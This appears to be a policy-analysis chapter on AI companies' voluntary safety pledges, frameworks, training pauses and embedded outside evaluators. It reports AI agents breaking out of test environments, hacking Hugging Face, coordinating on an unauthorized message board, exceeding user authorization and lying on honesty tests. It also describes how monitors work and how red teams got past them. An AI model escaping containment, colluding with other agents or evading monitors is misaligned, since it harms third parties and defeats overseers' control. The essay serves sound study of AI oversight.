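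Some of the companies that missed the deadline had a partial excuse. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft two months before the summit. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a smaller developer could argue that it had nothing to assess. But it had promised to publish by a set date, and it could have explained this in a page.

Missing that date seems to have had little consequence. The commitments contain no penalty, and the most visible result was a bad grade from a small nonprofit. In the inequality p × L ≥ G, the chance of detection, p, was close to 1 because anyone could look for the document, but the loss from being caught, L, was close to zero. Even so, ten of the 16 eventually published a framework. A public deadline can apparently have some effect without a penalty, at least when compliance is easy, and writing a policy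 is much easier than delaying a model.

By 2026, companies also faced legal pressure. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in American and European law approached. It still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth," partly because some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

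### Whether the pledges changed what companies did

A company can easily keep a promise to do what it already does. At Seoul, OpenAI's representative pointed to a framework the company had adopted the year before, and Microsoft's president traced his company's approach to 2016. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released detailed policies before they signed.

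Some of the White House commitments may have covered things companies already planned to do. Five days after the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. This fulfilled part of the second commitment, but companies rarely set up a joint organization in five days, so they had probably planned it before signing. The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study. Those companies may have cared more about safety, or had more staff to write about it, before anyone asked them for commitments.

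The indicators that every company met also required little sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government that they didn't share with the public. They did this through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Those agreements came after the pledge and may be one of its effects, but the other 14 companies had nothing comparable.

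The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best evidence that companies changed their behavior. Seven of the ten original signatories with a framework published their first one after making the pledge. METR knew of three detailed policies in August 2024, and its entry dated February 8, 2025 names eight companies, including Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft. Several of the new frameworks appeared in roughly the last week before the summit. The European Union's AI Act may have encouraged them too, but its duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, so the summit explains the timing better.

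Wang and colleagues scored the signatories only once and had no comparison group. Economists, by contrast, could show that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution because they had years of emissions data from chemical companies outside the program. For a stronger test of the White House commitments, researchers could apply the same 30 indicators to public documents from before July 2023 and to developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. If the signatories had improved no faster than the others, that would suggest the commitments recorded what was already happening.

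For now, the evidence suggests that the pledges, and Seoul's deadline in particular, led several companies to write and publish policies they might otherwise have kept vague or private. There is much less evidence that a pledge to a government ever made a company delay or cancel a model's release. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies tend not to keep safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group bases this claim on tracking how companies change or violate their safety policies, and its examples include OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

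## Companies' own safety frameworks and their promises to pause

A safety framework is much harder to follow than to publish when it requires a company to hold back a model it wants to train or sell. Anthropic had made the best-known promise to hold back models, and it narrowed that promise in February 2026. By the end of that year, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped or delayed some of their most important training.

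### How a framework works

A framework has four parts: a threshold for some dangerous capability, a test of whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the company must then have in place, and a decision by someone who can stop the work. xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually clear threshold. It ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to The Midas Project, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The exact threshold made the problem easy to spot, but nobody outside xAI had the authority to reject this excuse.

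Most thresholds in these frameworks are vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger, High and Critical, for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. It would be hard to decide whether a model that managed this once in fifty attempts meets the threshold.

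OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the document isn't much of a commitment because it has little on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work or how it will test its models. The commentary adds that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what it would do about a model rated Critical.

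Companies can also disagree with critics about when a test is due. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance." In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new safety tests, Google first replied that the older model's tests applied, and later said it had run additional ones.

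### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. If Anthropic couldn't have the next level's safeguards ready before a model needed them, it would pause both development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. (GovAI is a research organization that studies AI governance.)

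Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) introduced it as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems." It replaces the old promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors." According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

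That condition removes most of the promise's force. Anthropic later said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have a lead that it considers significant. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with full information takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic's new policy has a similar structure and lets Anthropic judge the size of its own lead.

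Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason, saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." An employee who reported that a model had crossed a threshold might halt the company's main project, so everyone involved had a reason to hope for a reassuring result. Karnofsky didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The pressure he described is a good reason not to let a company run the test that decides whether it must stop, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because Anthropic could have kept it and had someone else run the test.

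There is also a case for continuing even if the technology is dangerous. Roger Dearnaley gave a version of it in a comment on a blog post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a careful developer thinks things will go well with probability 0.8 if it leads the race, but only 0.6 if another developer does. By its own estimate, it would make the world less safe if it stopped while the others continued.

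The answer changes if a pause might persuade others to stop. Suppose things would go well with probability 0.9 if everyone paused (an invented figure), and let r be the chance that the others follow. Pausing first is then the better choice when

0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) ≥ 0.8,

which means that r must be at least two thirds. A developer with good evidence that its rivals would follow could therefore pause first, while one that was only guessing probably wouldn't. The argument also depends on the developer being right that it is the careful one, and every company in the race can believe this about itself.

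Critics had expected the promise to fail. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient," because the investors who pay for training runs expect returns. The Midas Project thinks the requirements were sound and failed because they applied only to Anthropic. Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier by describing a "race to the top," in which its good practices spread to other companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also set an example from second place, and that racing for the lead pushes the others to go faster.

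Anthropic announced the change openly, and the policy was voluntary, so the revision wasn't a breach. Anthropic lists three more versions, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, between April 2 and May 26, and version 3.4 followed on July 8. Five versions in less than five months may reflect fast learning, but they make it harder for outsiders to work out which rules applied when Anthropic made a particular decision.

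### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its framework. It said that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards," then "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. Under the exception's conditions, OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's.

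The clause makes some sense for misuse, because criminals who can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model gain less from a second model that will help them. It makes much less sense for models that act dangerously on their own. If one company's model breaks into other people's computers, a second company's model that does the same adds to the damage.

The last condition also protects less than it seems to, because it only requires OpenAI to be more protective than its least careful rival. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards of 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still be "more protective." The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself. To confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse, OpenAI would also need reliable evidence about them, and frontier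 developers mostly lack such evidence about one another.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A framework's wording can matter as much as its exceptions. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can carry out long programming tasks. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated it High in biology, like other recent models, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

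Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for extra safeguards in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken a new California law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it needed those safeguards only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly a model's ability to work on its own for a long time. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said that the safety report had tried to clarify it.

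The critics' reading of the text seems better. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a threshold for long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to measure. If so, no test can show that a model has crossed that threshold.

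OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that GPT-5.3-Codex complied. The public learned of the problem only because the company had published enough for a watchdog to notice. None of this proves that the model was dangerous.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. Outside organizations later investigated the incident.

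The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. A High rating mainly restricts release, while the safeguards for development start at Critical. OpenAI first rated a model Critical that September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and that model, Astra, had played no part in the incident. The models that escaped were still in testing and had no Critical rating, so the framework's weakest requirements applied to them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that OpenAI's monitoring hadn't covered every test and training run in which models used tools.

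OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions over the next five months are the best evidence that AI companies will sometimes hold back without a law forcing them to.

| Restraint | Dates | Main cause | Promised beforehand? | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | From August 7 | The framework | Yes, in outline | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The incident and early tests of Astra | No | Very little |
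| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | On hold by August 18, restarted August 28 | The incident and early tests of Astra | No | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | A new escape | Only for the activity at fault | Very little |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, held back as of November 18 | Internal tests | Only in general terms | That the model isn't on sale |
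| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | A stricter internal standard | No | Very little |

### The pauses in August

The slowdown on Astra is the clearest success for a framework. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Karnofsky had warned that companies would feel pressure to declare their models harmless, but OpenAI took precautions before its tests were conclusive. The recent scandal may have made that decision easier. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement.

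The other measures in August went further than the framework. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards) on its latest models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI didn't publish its start and end dates. OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra as reasons, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) it stressed that the measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. Still, it wrote that it now needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework," so the existing framework deserves little credit for the measures.

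OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### The September pause and the model OpenAI withheld

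In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI suspended much more than that run. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, eleven days after it stopped.

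OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed them before restarting. One of the flaws, in a widely used data-compression program, led to a public warning, which makes it unlikely that the pause was only for show.

Outsiders still had to take most of OpenAI's account on trust. OpenAI described the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in an earlier review. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).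 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, more than six weeks after training had resumed, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI probably lost more sales by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than it did from the eleven days. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized it to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. Some of those standards were new, since OpenAI had begun after July to require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

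OpenAI withheld a finished model on safety grounds, which the pledges of 2023 and 2024 had not clearly led any company to do. Withholding a model is also easier to check than a pause in training, since customers can see that they can't buy it, though they can't see why. A company might delay a product because it is unsafe, too expensive to run or worse than a competitor's, and safety is the most flattering explanation. In this case, the incidents earlier in the year make OpenAI's account believable.

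### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

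Nine months after it stopped promising to pause alone, Anthropic paused without waiting for its competitors. If the leading companies are three months apart, the six-week delay is nearly half that gap. Anthropic may have lost less ground than that, since, as Dearnaley points out, OpenAI had lost a comparable amount of time that autumn. But the delay counts against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can slow down unless the others do.

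It is also the hardest of these pauses to verify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. An outside observer would see busy data centers either way. The best reply in the thread was that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but few insiders could prove that a delay would have happened regardless.

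Both companies also had selfish reasons to pause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and each further escape could bring lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws. A developer also needs models that don't escape if it wants to sell them to businesses. Such escapes, like explosions at chemical plants, hurt the company too, so the pauses are weaker evidence that companies would pause over dangers that would fall mainly on strangers or had not yet caused a public embarrassment.

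The companies don't present these pauses as a substitute for rules. OpenAI cites its pause as a costly choice it made without knowing whether other developers kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he describes Anthropic's measures, including the delay, as experiments, not permanent commitments.

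## The White House Accord of 2026 and outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders could confirm very little about the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Two promises made that September could change this. In the White House accord, six companies committed to bringing in outside auditors. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let evaluators work inside their offices with roughly the access of an employee. The accord covers more companies, but the second promise is more specific and easier to judge because the companies and evaluators have published many of its terms.

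### Four layers of control

Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The text, quoted in The Western Journal, mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The second is an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

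Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever an AI agent contacts a forbidden server. The internal team plants 100 such contacts, and the monitor catches 95. An outside evaluator then plants 100 less obvious ones, and the monitor catches 60. (These figures are invented.) The board committee can now ask why the company's own test was so much easier, which it could not have done without the outside evaluation because it would have known only the internal result.

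The other three layers depend on the first, because there is little to examine if a company keeps no record of what its agents do in some training runs. OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of this kind in July.

The outside evaluator mainly checks the company's own system, as the auditors who certified chemical companies did. It assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended," and the company decides what those controls are meant to do.

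Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. A company that misses the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor will be embarrassed but will not have broken the law.

The accord's sentence about later codification sets no date or trigger, and it is weaker than the corresponding language in the White House commitments of 2023. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. A definition could help a legislature write a rule later, but it would not by itself require companies to do anything.

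### The pledge to let evaluators in

On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). He proposed three steps: embedding evaluators in AI companies, then coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and finally cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it and said that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

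Competition law helps explain why the first step is the easiest. A company can invite an evaluator on its own, but the second step requires an agreement with its rivals. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may generally lobby for a law together. They also have a lot of room to do joint safety research and set technical standards, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. But an agreement to release models later or train them more slowly looks more like a cartel restricting its output.

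Safety may not be an adequate defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the premise that competition itself is dangerous. A president's signature doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law either, because an exemption would take an act of Congress. The meetings planned under the accord therefore probably carry the least legal risk if companies discuss how to test models but not how fast to build them.

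Even the first step required negotiation. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence." But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. They feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. By October 8, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

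### What each evaluator got

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced four agreements on November 16. Apollo Research and Transluce, two of OpenAI's assessors, study how AI models behave. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. The terms below come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements that thezvi quotes.

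| | Staff and duration | Systems seen | Freedom to talk to employees | Company's redaction right | Who may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, in place by October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Employees may share information as with a colleague, outside those categories | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticize publicly | METR, with no company veto | METR takes no payment |
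| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and monitoring records | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before others talk in substance | Confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion | Apollo, in two reports | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Confidential information | METR | METR takes no payment |
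| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records | Approved researchers | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Confidential information | Goodfire, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

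METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised, with the main exception of model architecture (the model's design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architectural details when an assessment requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, which seems sensible because METR also has an agreement with OpenAI.

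OpenAI's terms are further from Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI links its program to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord asks for independent assessments but doesn't say how much the assessors should see, so OpenAI could comply with it and still break Altman's promise.

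One particularly awkward restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although it can study them. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so if a similar model had a serious problem today, Transluce would have to leave it out of its public report. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its nonprofit foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The committee could act on a dangerous finding, but the public might not know about it.

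### Conversations and attestations

Critics have objected most to the limits on evaluators' conversations with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She pointed out that employees are the people who can tell evaluators what they are missing.

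OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's concern about leaks is reasonable, but making assessors ask permission defeats the purpose when an employee wants to report something the company would rather hide. American regulators learned from a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant were sleeping on the job. A worried engineer at OpenAI might not go to Apollo if Apollo then had to tell OpenAI.

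Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it, meaning formally confirms it, or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that staff had switched off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records. If it found nothing conclusive, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

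Such remarks are worth checking because an engineer can misremember the week or know only part of what happened. An attestation also commits the company to a formal statement, which executives may make more carefully. But asking for one could reveal who talked, especially if few people knew about the monitor. Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, but they use them to supplement other evidence. Here OpenAI can keep an employee's account out of the report by refusing to attest to it, unless Apollo finds proof elsewhere.

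### What six days at OpenAI could establish

Outside evaluators had limited access in an earlier investigation. After the Hugging Face attack in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Their August report showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An outside team can establish facts like these fairly quickly if the company has kept the records and hands them over.

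However, the team could not read everything. To do so in six days on site, each of its three members would have had to read about 3,900 of those messages and files a day, or eight a minute for eight hours. The team therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often missed important details or were wrong and overconfident.

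This mattered more for conclusions about the agents' motives, which require interpretation, than for a count of agents, which a person can check against the logs. The investigators thought the agents had mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. That may be right, but it depends on how the investigators and their AI assistants interpreted many messages. They also spent six days on one incident, so they could not determine how often OpenAI's agents had done similar things elsewhere. METR's own proposal for investigating incidents goes further and includes interviews with employees and a study of the training that might have encouraged the behavior, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

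Short visits by outside evaluators are much better for refuting a company's safety claim than for supporting one. METR lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. One successful attack is enough to prove that a monitor can fail, but three weeks without one wouldn't have proved that it was secure.

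### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, thinks even METR's team at Anthropic is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, and says something will go unreviewed. John Strand, who owns a security company, was more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week."

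Whether Krell is right depends partly on how rare the problem is. Suppose a company has records of 100,000 agent runs and the evaluators read 200 of them, chosen at random. If the agents misbehaved in a fraction f of the runs, the chance of seeing at least one bad run is about

1 − (1 − f)^200.

When f is 1 percent, this chance is 87 percent. When f is 0.1 percent, it falls to 18 percent, and the evaluators would have to read about 2,000 runs to bring it back to 87 percent. The size of the company hardly affects the result. A small team can probably find a common problem at a huge developer, but it may miss a rare one, and a single bad run of a dangerous AI could cause serious harm.

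The calculation only works if the evaluators can sample at random from a complete list and recognize misbehavior. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run but can't say much about smaller ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Letting six people sample everything might do more to catch rare problems than sending six more to study the same run.

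Better access doesn't solve every problem with the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the difficulty grows when many agents work together. An evaluator with excellent access might still find no problems in a system that later does something nobody thought to test for.

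### What the public can check after redaction

A report that METR published on November 5 showed how much a company with the right to redact can remove. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let it interview staff and see data on training, computing and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

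The finding bears directly on Anthropic's safety framework. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from her reading of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Outsiders had enough access to question whether a company had reached one of its own limits, which they could hardly have done from public documents alone.

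But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He also said this review was separate from the embedded evaluator program.

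McCandlish has a point, since detailed information about capabilities can speed up a race. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the same details private. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more for a given redaction. They have to rely on METR, whose own researchers weren't sure how to interpret the data. It would help if a second evaluator or a government agency could read the full version and say whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

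Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot exercise with four companies, says that the only redactions important to its conclusions are those it explicitly notes. Any evaluator could include a statement like this, which lets readers judge how far they can rely on the public evidence.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

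Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have had a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria also call for financial independence. Accenture may do honest work, but it seems to have a lot to lose if its report upsets Anthropic.

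OpenAI's choice of Goodfire also raises the question of whether the evaluator is independent. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. Still, thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because it will help OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs. That could make the models safer without giving the public much of an outside check.

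METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, including commitments of about $71 million that it raised in six months of 2026. It isn't completely independent, since AI companies give it free use of their models and could refuse to invite it back. But it has criticized Anthropic, even though Anthropic controlled its access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its central claim. Among other problems, it found that a survey of model use was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR far more access later that year.

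Newer evaluators may find it harder to criticize the companies they review. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It's reasonable to build trust gradually, but the prospect of more access gives SecureBio a reason to go easy on Anthropic in its first review.

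Financial auditing has faced the same conflict of interest. After Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put an independent board committee in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and created a body to inspect auditors. The accord includes a board committee that receives auditors' reports, but not the other protections.

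### The comparison with bank examiners

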